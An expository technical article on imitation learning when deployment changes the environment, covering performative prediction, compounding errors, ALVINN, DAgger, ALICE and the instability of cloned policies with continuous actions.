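# Imitation learning when the environment responds to the imitator

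## Background: what imitation learning assumes and how an environment can respond

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. The record comes from a demonstrator, a person or program that already performs the task. A learning algorithm turns the record into a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This learned policy, the imitator, then acts in the demonstrator's place. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write down a reward, a numerical score for how well the task went. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that in many domains it is simple to demonstrate a behaviour and hard to design a reward that elicits it. Most papers call the demonstrator an "expert", but this paper puts no condition on the demonstrator's skill, and the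 theory works for any policy, good or bad.

Imitation learning dates from the late 1980s, when the driving system ALVINN learned to map camera images to steering commands. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists robotics, video games, medical treatment and text generation among the later uses. A language model trained to predict the next word of human text is an imitator in the same sense.

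Imitation learning theory usually treats the record of demonstrations as a sample from a fixed distribution. But when an imitator acts, it changes the situations it meets, and it may also change how people around it behave, the rules of its environment, and the record its successor will learn from.

### A two-state example

Suppose a supervisor in a shop with two tills checks the queue every five minutes and decides whether to run one till or both. The state is the length of the queue, either short or long, and the action is the number of tills running. The transition rules give the probability of the next state, given the current state and action. In this example, a short queue with one till running turns long with probability 0.1. A long queue turns short with probability 0.9 if both tills are running and 0.1 if only one is. The supervisor always runs one till when the queue is short, and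 runs both with probability 0.75 when the queue is long. States, actions, transition rules, a starting distribution and a reward make up a Markov decision process, the standard setting for this kind of theory.

Under the supervisor's policy a long queue clears with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so in the long run the queue is long 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5 per cent of the time. This is the long queue's occupancy. A policy's occupancy measure gives how often it visits each state, or each pair of state and action, when it runs in a given environment. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) defines it for each step *h* as the probability of a given state and action at that step. "Long queue, two tills" has an occupancy of 9.4 per cent. "Short queue, two tills" has an occupancy of zero, so the record contains no evidence about how a second till affects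 a short queue.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, picks the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable:

$$\pi_I=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)$$

Here *n* is the number of recordings, *H* the number of steps in each, and Π the set of policies the learner can represent. Suppose the shop has 800 recorded decisions. The queue was long in 100 of them, and the supervisor opened the second till in 75 of those. If the imitator opens it with probability *p* when the queue is long, the long-queue part of the objective is 75 log *p* + 25 log(1 − *p*), which is greatest at *p* = 0.75.

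This objective does not include the transition rules. The probability of a whole recording is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of action terms and transition terms. The transition terms are the same for every candidate policy, so they don't affect which policy maximizes the likelihood. Foster and colleagues can therefore treat behaviour cloning as maximum-likelihood estimation over entire trajectories, even though it fits one action at a time.

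### What a fixed environment fixes

A "fixed environment" is one whose transition rules stay fixed. The phrase is slightly misleading, because even an ordinary Markov decision process responds to each action, as when opening a till shortens the queue. Under fixed rules, two tills clear a long queue with probability 0.9, regardless of who runs them or what that person's habits have been over the past year. The training objective also fixes the distribution of states to the one recorded. It gives long queues a weight of 12.5 per cent because the supervisor met them that often, regardless of how often the candidate policy would meet them.

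A notation with two indices keeps these matters apart. It comes from performative reinforcement learning, the study of policies that alter the environment in which they run, and Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it. With the action probabilities written out, the probability of a trajectory τ is

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}_{\pi'}(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{k\ge 0}\pi(a_k\mid s_k)\,P_{\pi'}(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)$$

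where ρ is the distribution of starting states. The superscript π is the policy that acts. The subscript π′ is the policy to which the environment has adapted. Writing $\pi_D$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\pi_I$ for the imitator's, there are three distributions to consider:

- $\mathbb{P}^{\pi_D}_{\pi_D}$, from which the recordings come;
- $\mathbb{P}^{\pi_I}_{\pi_D}$, the imitator acting in the environment as the demonstrator left it;
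- $\mathbb{P}^{\pi_I}_{\pi_I}$, the imitator acting once the environment has adapted to it.

Ordinary imitation learning assumes that $P_{\pi'}$ is the same for every π′, so the subscript is unnecessary and the last two distributions are identical.

The same indices split the imitator's shortfall. Let $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ be the expected total reward when π acts in the environment adapted to π′. Then

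$$V^{\pi_D}_{\pi_D}-V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_I}=\big(V^{\pi_D}_{\pi_D}-V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_D}\big)+\big(V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_D}-V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_I}\big)$$

The difference $V^{\pi_D}_{\pi_D}-V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_D}$ is the value lost through imperfect copying, which the classical guarantees bound. The difference $V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_D}-V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_I}$ is the value lost through the environment's adaptation, which is zero in a fixed environment. If the environment responds only to the policy itself and had finished adapting to the demonstrator when the recordings were made, an exact copy incurs neither loss. For a near copy, the loss from adaptation is small only if a small change in policy provokes a small response, and recordings of one demonstrator provide no evidence of whether it does.

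Suppose the shop's imitator opens the second till at a long queue with probability 0.375, half the supervisor's rate, so that a long queue clears with probability 0.4. If customers keep coming as before, the queue is long 20 per cent of the time. If some customers instead go elsewhere because of the wait, and a short queue turns long with probability only 0.05, the queue is long 11 per cent of the time. The imitator then looks slightly better than the supervisor by this measure, even though the shop has lost some of its trade.

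### Five kinds of response

In the mildest response, the environment's rules stay the same, but the imitator acts a little differently from the demonstrator and so visits different states. In the notation, the superscript changes from $\pi_D$ to $\pi_I$ while *P* is unchanged. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct response to each input does not. The imitator's errors can compound over a long run, so low error on the recorded demonstrations does not guarantee success in operation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to views absent from the demonstrations.

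An imitator can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. Suppose the supervisor opens the second till on seeing a coach pull into the car park, and the record does not show the car park. In the recordings an open second till is good evidence of a coach, and so of more openings to come. An imitator that predicts each action from the whole history will learn this. Then it opens the till once by chance, and carries on as though a coach had arrived. The term that moves is the policy factor, which now depends on the history $h_k$ and contains a guess about the hidden cause *u*:

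$$\pi_I(a_k\mid h_k)=\sum_u \pi_D(a_k\mid s_k,u)\;p(u\mid h_k)$$

The guess $p(u\mid h_k)$ about the hidden cause $u$ is sound only when the demonstrator chose the earlier actions. Using it when the imitator chose them leads to errors that *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls delusions. The paper proposes that a model treat its own actions as interventions, which carry no information about their hidden causes. The problem arises only when a hidden cause exists.

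Then there are other agents. Transition rules usually contain them silently, as an average over what they do: if σ(*b* | *s*) is the probability that the others take action *b*, then

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \sigma(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

As long as σ, the other agents' behaviour, stays the same, those agents can be treated as a fixed part of the environment. If a rival shop changes its opening hours because of how the imitator runs its tills, σ depends on the imitator's policy, and so does *P*, which then takes the subscript. Because such agents have their own aims, it also matters whether any of them would gain by behaving differently. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) therefore separates the value gap, which measures how much worse the outcome is when nobody else changes behaviour, from a regret gap that also accounts for such changes.

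A model can let the rules change after deployment without specifying who reacts or why. Here the subscript of *P* changes directly, and the reward can change too. Mandal and colleagues mention pedestrians and drivers who adjust to autonomous vehicles, and recommender systems that alter who uses a platform and how they use it. They describe the environment by a response function and assign it no goals, which makes the formulation more general than a game but less informative about where the response will lead.

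Finally, the demonstrations can change. The discussion so far assumes that the record comes from $\mathbb{P}^{\pi_D}_{\pi_D}$. If the shop trains a new imitator every year on the latest logs, part of each new record comes from the previous imitator, and both indices of the *training* distribution change. This can happen even if customers never react. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) treats retraining as a closed loop between model and data, and includes the case of language models trained on mixtures of real and model-generated text.

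### Stable and optimal predictions

The vocabulary for environments that adapt to a model comes from research on prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's opening example, a bank judges an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. More broadly, performativity is the effect that deploying a model has on the distribution of the data later used to evaluate or retrain it.

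Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that it brings about itself, $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$. A model is performatively optimal if no other has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if

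$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

so that, with the data held as its deployment made them, no other model fits them better. Retraining a stable model returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a coin that carries a visible mark *x*, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*x*, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where μ is the mark's real influence and ε is the prediction's influence. Under squared loss, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

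Suppose μ = ε = 0.2. Before any model is deployed, the best fit is θ = 0.2. Deploying that model makes a +1 coin land heads 74 per cent of the time, so retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually settles at 0.25. At that point the model predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads for a +1 coin, which matches the actual frequency. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts 83 per cent when the actual frequency is 77 per cent, but its mean squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

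Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call this second route to a low loss steering, as opposed to learning. An imitator that steers the world towards situations in which the demonstrator is easy to copy will score well on agreement, but may be no more useful. Performative optimality is therefore only as good a target as the loss used to define it. Stability has its own weakness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model even though a better one may exist. Both notions also apply to policies in sequential problems. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier work on these problems had aimed only at stable policies.

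### Dynamic inference

*Dynamic Inference* (Xu, 2021) gave an early formulation in which estimates affect later data, with imitation as a special case. In each round, an observer sees $X_i$ and estimates an unknown quantity $Y_i$ that depends on $X_i$. The next observation, $X_{i+1}$, depends on both $X_i$ and the estimate. The aim is to minimise the total expected loss over all rounds. Xu proves that this is a Markov decision process with the observations as states and the estimates as actions, so dynamic programming can solve it by working backwards from the last round.

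Suppose the observation *X*, the quantity *Y* and the observer's estimate of *Y* are each 0 or 1. *Y* equals 1 with probability 0.1 when *X* = 0, and with probability 0.6 when *X* = 1. An estimate of 0 flips the observation for the next round, and an estimate of 1 leaves it unchanged. If the observer sees *X* = 1 with two rounds to go, guessing 1 is best for the current round, but guessing 1 in both rounds gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 expected errors. Guessing 0 in both rounds gives only 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, because the first guess moves the observation to 0, where *Y* is easier to predict.

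If *Y* is the demonstrator's action and the estimate is the imitator's, this becomes what Xu calls an imitation game, and the optimal imitator sometimes takes an action the demonstrator probably would not. The transition rules are known and do not adapt, so the only one of the five responses present is the change in states visited. The sequel, *Bayesian Learning for Dynamic Inference* (Xu and Guan, 2023), drops the assumption that the demonstrator's behaviour is known. In its notation, each new state follows from the demonstrator's last action in the training data but from the imitator's during deployment.

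### Choices that every formulation has to make

Whether a change counts as a response by the environment depends on how the state is defined, and this choice is closely tied to how fast the change comes. If the state includes customers' opinion of the shop, their drift towards a rival is an ordinary transition under fixed rules; otherwise, it appears as a change in the rules. The simpler description with $P_{\pi'}$ is reasonable when the environment settles quickly compared with how often the policy changes. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that traffic may settle within hours of new route advice, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a lender's model works. For slow cases they describe a stateful version, in which the new data distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the deployed model. They also ask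 what the people who respond can know. The basic definitions let them react to a model's exact parameters, though most people see only its outputs.

A separate decision is what the imitator should match, which could be the demonstrator's actions in each state, the occupancy measure, the value achieved, or an equilibrium among several agents. In a fixed environment, matching the actions exactly also matches the occupancy and the value. Matching only the value is less demanding. Viano and colleagues describe learners that recover only enough to equal the demonstrator's return, while visiting quite different states. Once the environment adapts, even matching the occupancy proves little about whether the imitator has succeeded, as the example of the shop with the missing customers showed.

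The target also affects how much access the learner needs. An offline learner has only the recordings. An interactive learner can run its own policy and ask what the demonstrator would do in the states that come up. Some learners can act in the environment but cannot query the demonstrator, and others see the demonstrator's states but not the actions. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner able to represent the demonstrator's value function, but perhaps not the policy, can succeed with interactive queries. Without stronger assumptions, the same learner working offline needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the set of possible demonstrator policies. Xu and Guan make the related point that a deployed offline imitator that no longer sees the demonstrator's actions learns nothing more about the demonstrator, however long it runs.

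Access to the environment's response is even more limited. In the setting of Mandal and colleagues, the learner must deploy a policy to see how the environment responds, and it can sample the adapted environment only through that policy. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has deployed a series of models in the real world and recorded the responses. Experiments on performative prediction have used synthetic data, or real data sets to which researchers added a response they designed.

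## A car trained on recorded driving

When a car learns to steer from recordings of a human driver, the transition rules stay fixed as long as other drivers behave as they did in the recordings, and only the visited states change. If the human kept to the middle of the lane, an imitator that drifts half a metre to the right may have to choose a steering angle for a view that the recordings don't contain.

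### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University met this problem with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab. The first version, described in *ALVINN*, learned from simulated road images. A computer needed about six hours to draw 1,200 of them. After training, the network could follow a 400-metre path through campus woodland at up to 3.5 miles per hour. Pomerleau recalls in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained on gentle artificial bends became confused at a sharp real one.

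Pomerleau then switched to training the network while a person drove. The network was tiny, with a 30-by-32-pixel camera image as input, five hidden units, and 30 outputs that ran from sharp left to sharp right. It was trained to match the person's current steering direction, a method called behaviour cloning. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau identified two faults in this method. Because a person drives down the centre of the road, the training images never show the view from a van that has strayed and must get back. The network also tends to lose what it has learned about curves after a long straight stretch.

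Pomerleau solved both problems by generating the missing examples. Software made 14 more images from each camera image, showing the view as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to six degrees. To give each new image a steering direction, he assumed that the person had been steering towards a point a fixed distance ahead, and computed the direction that would bring the displaced van to the same point. The network trained on a store of 200 images, with 15 replaced in each training cycle, so that older situations stayed in the training data for longer. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

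This worked because Pomerleau knew the camera's geometry and had a reasonable rule for how a displaced van should steer. Few tasks offer both. Shifted images also don't supply everything a short recording leaves out. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a later paper on ALVINN, notes that a typical four-minute training run contains few or no passing cars, and that the network may drive erratically when one appears.

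### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm the missing recoveries can do. Suppose a drive consists of *T* decisions, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the imitator would choose a different action from the demonstrator at step *t*, in the state the demonstrator had reached. Let *e* be the average of these probabilities over the drive, which is the error rate that a test on held-out recordings measures.

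Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in the demonstrator's states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most $e_t$. After that nothing is certain. In the worst case the imitator never recovers, and pays the full cost of 1 at step *t* and at every later step, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps in all. Writing *J* for the expected total cost of a drive and adding up the possible times of the first mistake gives

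$$J(\pi_I)-J(\pi_D)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\;=\;T^2e$$

With an error rate of 0.0001 and a drive of 1,000 decisions, the expected number of mistakes would be 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 if mistakes did not spread. If the error rate is the same at every step and the car never recovers, the sum in the middle is 0.0001 × 1,000 × 1,001 / 2, or about 50, slightly more than the exact count of 48. About 90 per cent of drives contain no mistakes. In the rest, the car is lost for about half the drive on average.

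The full $T^2e$, which is 100 here, applies when all the risk of error is in the first decision. An imitator that gets that decision wrong with probability 0.1, and would make no mistakes in the demonstrator's later states, has the same average error rate of 0.0001. In one run out of ten, it goes wrong at the first step and stays wrong for all 1,000 steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that no better bound holds in general, citing an example by Kääriäinen. In that example, a program predicts a sequence in which each item depends on the one before. During training it receives the correct previous item as input, but in use it has only its own last prediction. With the numbers above, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 47 expected mistakes.

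If better accuracy were the only remedy, the error rate would have to fall by a factor of 500, to 0.0000002, to bring the expected number of mistakes back down to 0.1 in the steady case. Doubling the length of the drive would then quadruple the expected number of mistakes.

Recovery matters more. If the car always gets back to the centre of the lane within 20 steps, each mistake adds at most 20 to the total, and the expected total is at most about 2. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, therefore advises reading *T* as an effective horizon, the longest time a single mistake can have effects, rather than as the number of decisions in the task.

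### DAgger

A driver who knows how to recover does not help an imitator that has never seen it done. The quadratic bound starts from the error rate on the demonstrator's states. Ross and colleagues prove a better one that starts from the error rate on the imitator's own states, here written *e*′. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Then

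$$J(\pi_I)\;\le\;J(\pi_D)+u\,T\,e'$$

To see why, we can start with a drive in which the demonstrator makes every decision, then hand the decisions to the imitator one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover changes one decision, in a state the imitator has reached, and the demonstrator handles everything that follows. The handover makes the drive no worse if the two agree, and worse by at most *u* if they disagree. Summing over *T* handovers gives the bound.

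If the cost counts disagreements with the demonstrator, *u* is 1. If the demonstrator can recover from any mistake in a few steps, *u* is small and doesn't depend on the length of the drive. But if a mistake can send the car over a cliff, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again.

Behaviour cloning makes *e* small but does not directly control *e*′, because nobody has labelled the states the imitator will reach. One remedy, from Ross and Bagnell, is to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy drives the first step, the demonstrator then takes over, and the resulting data are used to train the policy for the second step, and so on. Each policy trains on the states it will meet, but a drive of 1,000 decisions would need 1,000 policies.

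DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, achieves much the same with one policy:

1. Record the demonstrator driving, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy drive. For each state it reaches, the demonstrator gives the action that he or she would have taken. The algorithm stores this answer, but the car does what the policy chose.
3. Add the new states and answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
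4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for *N* rounds, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator may also make a randomly chosen share of the decisions, which shrinks as training goes on. This keeps a poor first policy from filling the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

The proof that this works treats the rounds as a game of online learning. In round *i* the learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$. It then faces a loss function $\ell_i$, which scores any policy π by its disagreement with the demonstrator on the states that $\pi_i$ visited. A learning method has no regret if, over many rounds, its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight:

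$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0$$

The term $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the loss of policy $\pi_i$ on the states it visits, which is the quantity *e*′ in the linear bound. The left side is the average of these losses over the rounds. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so its *e*′ is no greater than the right side. Retraining on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best over all past rounds combined. This strategy, known as follow-the-leader, has no regret when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola.

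The minimum on the right side, $e_N$, is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. If each round has unlimited data and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to *uT*, the cost of one of the policies exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $uTe_N$ plus a constant. For the drive of 1,000 decisions, with *u* = 1 and $e_N$ = 0.0001, $uTe_N$ is 0.1.

The guarantee depends on $e_N$, which may be well above the error rate on the demonstrator's states because the collected states include those reached through early policies' mistakes. According to Bagnell, either the combined data become too hard to fit or some policy performs well. That policy need not be the last one. The guarantee also assumes strongly convex losses, which large neural networks don't have, though Bagnell reports that the method is remarkably effective even where this condition fails.

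Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three tasks, including the racing game Super Tux Kart. A linear rule steered the kart using the colours of a shrunken screen image, on a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off. The cloned policy did not improve with more data, because additional good laps looked much like the earlier ones. According to Bagnell, it failed three to four times a lap. Ross and Bagnell's earlier method SMILe, which gradually mixes learned policies in with the demonstrator's, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never after 15.

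The second task was Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as demonstrator. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings had no examples of what to do when pressed up against one. DAgger's policies got stuck there during training, and the planner then provided the action to take. DAgger's best version, which let the planner make some early decisions, covered an average of 3,030 units per stage, where a full stage is about 4,200 to 4,300. The planner's early help made only a little difference here, since the version without it averaged 2,980.

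The third task was reading handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous predicted letter as a clue. Cloning identified 83.6 per cent of letters and DAgger 85.5 per cent. A modest gain is to be expected, because a wrong letter affects only a small part of the next input, while a wrong turn in the racing game changes the whole image.

DAgger's main drawback is how much of the demonstrator's time it takes. Fifteen laps of the kart track require about 15,000 steering corrections, or 50 minutes of driving at five decisions a second. The theory allows for many more. A thousand rounds of 1,000 decisions would need a million corrections, and the finite-data version of the theorem requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of *T*. A planning program can supply corrections at any hour, but a person has to keep making them quickly while the car ignores them. On a real road, someone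 also has to sit in the car while a half-trained policy drives it.

### When recordings are enough

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) ask when a learner can do without these queries. Their answer depends on whether the learner's set of policies includes the demonstrator's and whether the demonstrator visits every state the learner will visit. They assume unlimited recordings, so any remaining error comes from the limits of the learner.

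| Regime | Can the learner represent the demonstrator's policy? | Do the recordings cover the learner's states? | What keeps the extra cost from growing with *T*²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | More recordings and a flexible enough model |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least thinly | A simulator and the existing recordings |
| Hard | No | No | New queries to the demonstrator, if mistakes are repairable |

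In the easy regime, the error rate falls to zero with enough data, so there are no errors to compound. In the hard regime, the learner will make some mistakes whatever it does, and some of them lead to situations the demonstrator has never been in. The learner cannot work out from the recordings what the demonstrator would do there, however much computation it uses.

In the Goldilocks regime, so named because it is neither too easy nor too hard, the learner visits no state more than *C* times as often as the demonstrator does. If a driver is near the edge of the lane 1 per cent of the time and the imitator is there 10 per cent of the time, *C* is 10, provided that no other state has a larger ratio. Plain cloning then has an extra cost of at most *TCue*, which is 1 in the running example with *u* = 1. This bound is ten times the ideal of 0.1 but far below 50.

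To remove the factor *C*, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). ALICE runs the current policy in a simulator and estimates the ratio of how often that policy visits each recorded state to how often the demonstrator did. It weights the recorded decisions by these ratios, retrains, and repeats. In the lane example, each recorded decision near the edge gets a weight of ten. The weights matter because a limited policy cannot be right everywhere, and they make it more accurate in the states it will visit often. With a weighted error rate of $e_w$ and an error of γ in the estimated ratios, the extra cost is at most $Tu(e_w+\gamma)$.

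So a good simulator can replace the demonstrator if the recordings contain at least a few examples of recovery. Recordings of a perfectly steady driver contain none, and weighting cannot create them. Spencer and colleagues also give an example in which recovery takes *k* steps. There, the total error of cloning and ALICE can still reach order $T^2e$, while DAgger's stays at $kTe$. If recovery is impossible, the total error of all three can be quadratic in $T$.

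### Why copying the last action misleads

The previous action is a particularly awkward input for a driving policy. Suppose a driver makes five decisions a second and switches between accelerator and brake once every ten seconds. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong once in 50 decisions, or 2 per cent of the time. A policy that responds to traffic lights and pedestrians but gets 3 per cent of decisions wrong will look worse on the recordings. When the copying policy drives, however, the previous action is its own, so if it starts by accelerating, it never brakes.

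Learned policies show milder versions of the same thing. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that brakes by mistake and keeps braking, because braking at one moment was the best predictor of braking at the next in its training data. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this pattern "causal confusion" in 2019 and treated it as a failure to identify what causes the demonstrator's actions. Spencer and colleagues disagree, because the learner in those experiments has access to everything that influenced the demonstrator, so no hidden cause can mislead it. Cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering all situations and a model able to represent the demonstrator.

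They attribute the problem to ordinary covariate shift, which feedback makes worse. The learner's few errors cluster at the moments when the action should change, which are the moments that matter. They accept that there would be a real causal problem if the driver acted on something missing from the recordings.

ALVINN had a similar weakness, though feedback from earlier actions didn't cause it. On a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer largely by the ditch. Driving the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side. Both the ditch and the last action are useful clues in the recordings but bad ones on the road. Recording on a wider range of roads would show that the ditch is unreliable, but the last action will look reliable in any recording of a competent driver.

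### What the benchmarks leave out

Although cloning can go badly wrong, Spencer and colleagues found that it mostly does well on the standard tests of imitation learning. They trained programs by reinforcement learning to serve as demonstrators, recorded 25 runs of each, and cloned them. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the clone matched the demonstrator's perfect score of 500. On the simulated walking robots, the clone scored 3,258 to the demonstrator's 3,554 on Hopper, and 5,349 to 5,496 on Walker2d. The only sizeable gap was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the clone scored 3,353 to the demonstrator's 4,186, but scores varied so much between runs that this gap is hard to interpret.

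Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime, because one neural network is copying another and can observe everything important. Earlier papers had reported poor results for cloning, but better optimisation and different models gave reasonable ones. Adding the previous action as an input lowered the average score on Walker2d from 5,349 to 4,451, which is consistent with the braking car example, though results again varied widely between runs.

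This criticism undermines much of the evidence for sophisticated methods, including the paper's own method, ALICE. The paper's experiments measure only cloning, because cloning left ALICE no room to improve, so the case for ALICE is theoretical. The paper calls for benchmarks in which the learner uses a different kind of model from the demonstrator's but the recordings still cover the necessary states. The score should be how often the learner disagrees with the demonstrator in the states the learner itself reaches, with well-tuned cloning as the floor for performance and DAgger as the ceiling.

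### Continuous steering

So far, each action has counted as either right or wrong. That works for the choice of whether to brake, but steering angles are continuous. If the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees and the imitator turns it by 2.001, the imitator has made a mistake by this standard. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for a simple class of smooth functions, a learner with *n* exact samples can get within about 1/*n* of the correct value on average and still count as wrong with probability 1.

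With an error rate of 1, the quadratic bound allows a cost of $T^2$, which is useless because a drive can cost at most *T*. The guarantees of Foster and colleagues for logarithmic loss, which need not worsen with the length of the task, have the same problem with deterministic continuous actions. It is more sensible to measure the distance between the two actions, and then ask how far small differences in steering can grow.

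The imitator's errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that look easy to control. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems that are exponentially stable, meaning that if two copies start slightly apart and receive the same inputs, the distance between them shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, after a possible initial increase. They require this both when nobody controls the system and when the demonstrator does. The demonstrator and the system's rules are smooth and deterministic, and the learner does not know the system's rules.

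The theorem concerns learners that use only recordings and return a "simple" policy. Such a policy depends only on the current state and responds smoothly to it, and any randomness in it is the same in every state. For some families of problems, a learner can make its average error on the demonstrator's states as small as some $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as the number of recordings *n* grows. But for every learner of this kind, some problem in the family produces an error in operation of at least a constant times

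$$\min\{1.05^{T}\,\epsilon_n,\;c\}$$

where *c* depends on how smooth the policy must be. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200, which is 40 seconds of driving at five decisions a second. It makes no difference whether the learner clones actions, infers the demonstrator's goals or knows the cost function, as long as it cannot interact with the system.

The proof rests on two systems that look identical in the recordings and need opposite corrections. Each has a state with two coordinates, and in the relevant part of the recordings the first coordinate, call it *x*, is always zero. Once the learner has copied the demonstrator's response to the other coordinate, only its response to *x* remains open. Call the strength of that response *a*. With one choice of the construction's parameter, *x* evolves as

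$$x_{t+1}=(1.2+a)\,x_t\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_{t+1}=(-0.95+a)\,x_t$$

depending on which system the learner is in. An offset dies out only if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1. The first system therefore needs *a* between −2.2 and −0.2, and the second needs it between −0.05 and 1.95. No value satisfies both. The best compromise is −0.125, which multiplies the size of an offset by 1.075 at every step in either system, or about 37 times over 50 steps. A small learning error elsewhere in the state space provides the initial offset.

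Both systems would stay stable without any control. In the first system, a link between the two coordinates stops *x* from growing, but copying the demonstrator's response to the other coordinate cancels this link. A partial copy can therefore be less stable than no control, and simulations of a system of this kind support this. As training went on, the error on held-out recordings fell while the error in operation rose. Random inputs and no inputs both led to larger deviations at first but did better than every learned policy in the long run.

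The theorem does not cover a learner that knows the system's rules, since such a learner could rule out policies that make the system unstable. Some systems are stable only while the demonstrator controls them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in such systems the error can grow like $2^T$ for any policy, provided that the state has enough dimensions. The number required grows with the logarithm of *T*.

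### Richer policies and action chunks

For systems that are stable on their own, the construction can fail if any one of the restrictions on the policy is dropped. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single coordinate that follows $x_{t+1}=\pm\rho x_t+u_t$, where $u_t$ is the policy's action, ρ is greater than 1, and the learner doesn't know the sign. Of the actions $+\rho x_t$ and $-\rho x_t$, one brings the coordinate to zero and the other multiplies its size by 2ρ. A policy that alternates between them reaches zero within two steps. A policy with a memory can try one and work out the sign from the result.

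A policy that picks one of the two at random has an even chance of removing the offset at each step, so after ten steps the offset is still there in only about one run in a thousand, but in that run it is enormous. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some penalty remains for a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, although it may be much smaller than for simple policies.

Several popular techniques in robotics produce such policies. A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, so its randomness can depend on the state. Action chunking means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out before using a new observation. Roboticists usually justify diffusion policies by the need to imitate people who perform a task in several ways, but Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that these policies may help even when the demonstrator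 performs the task in only one way.

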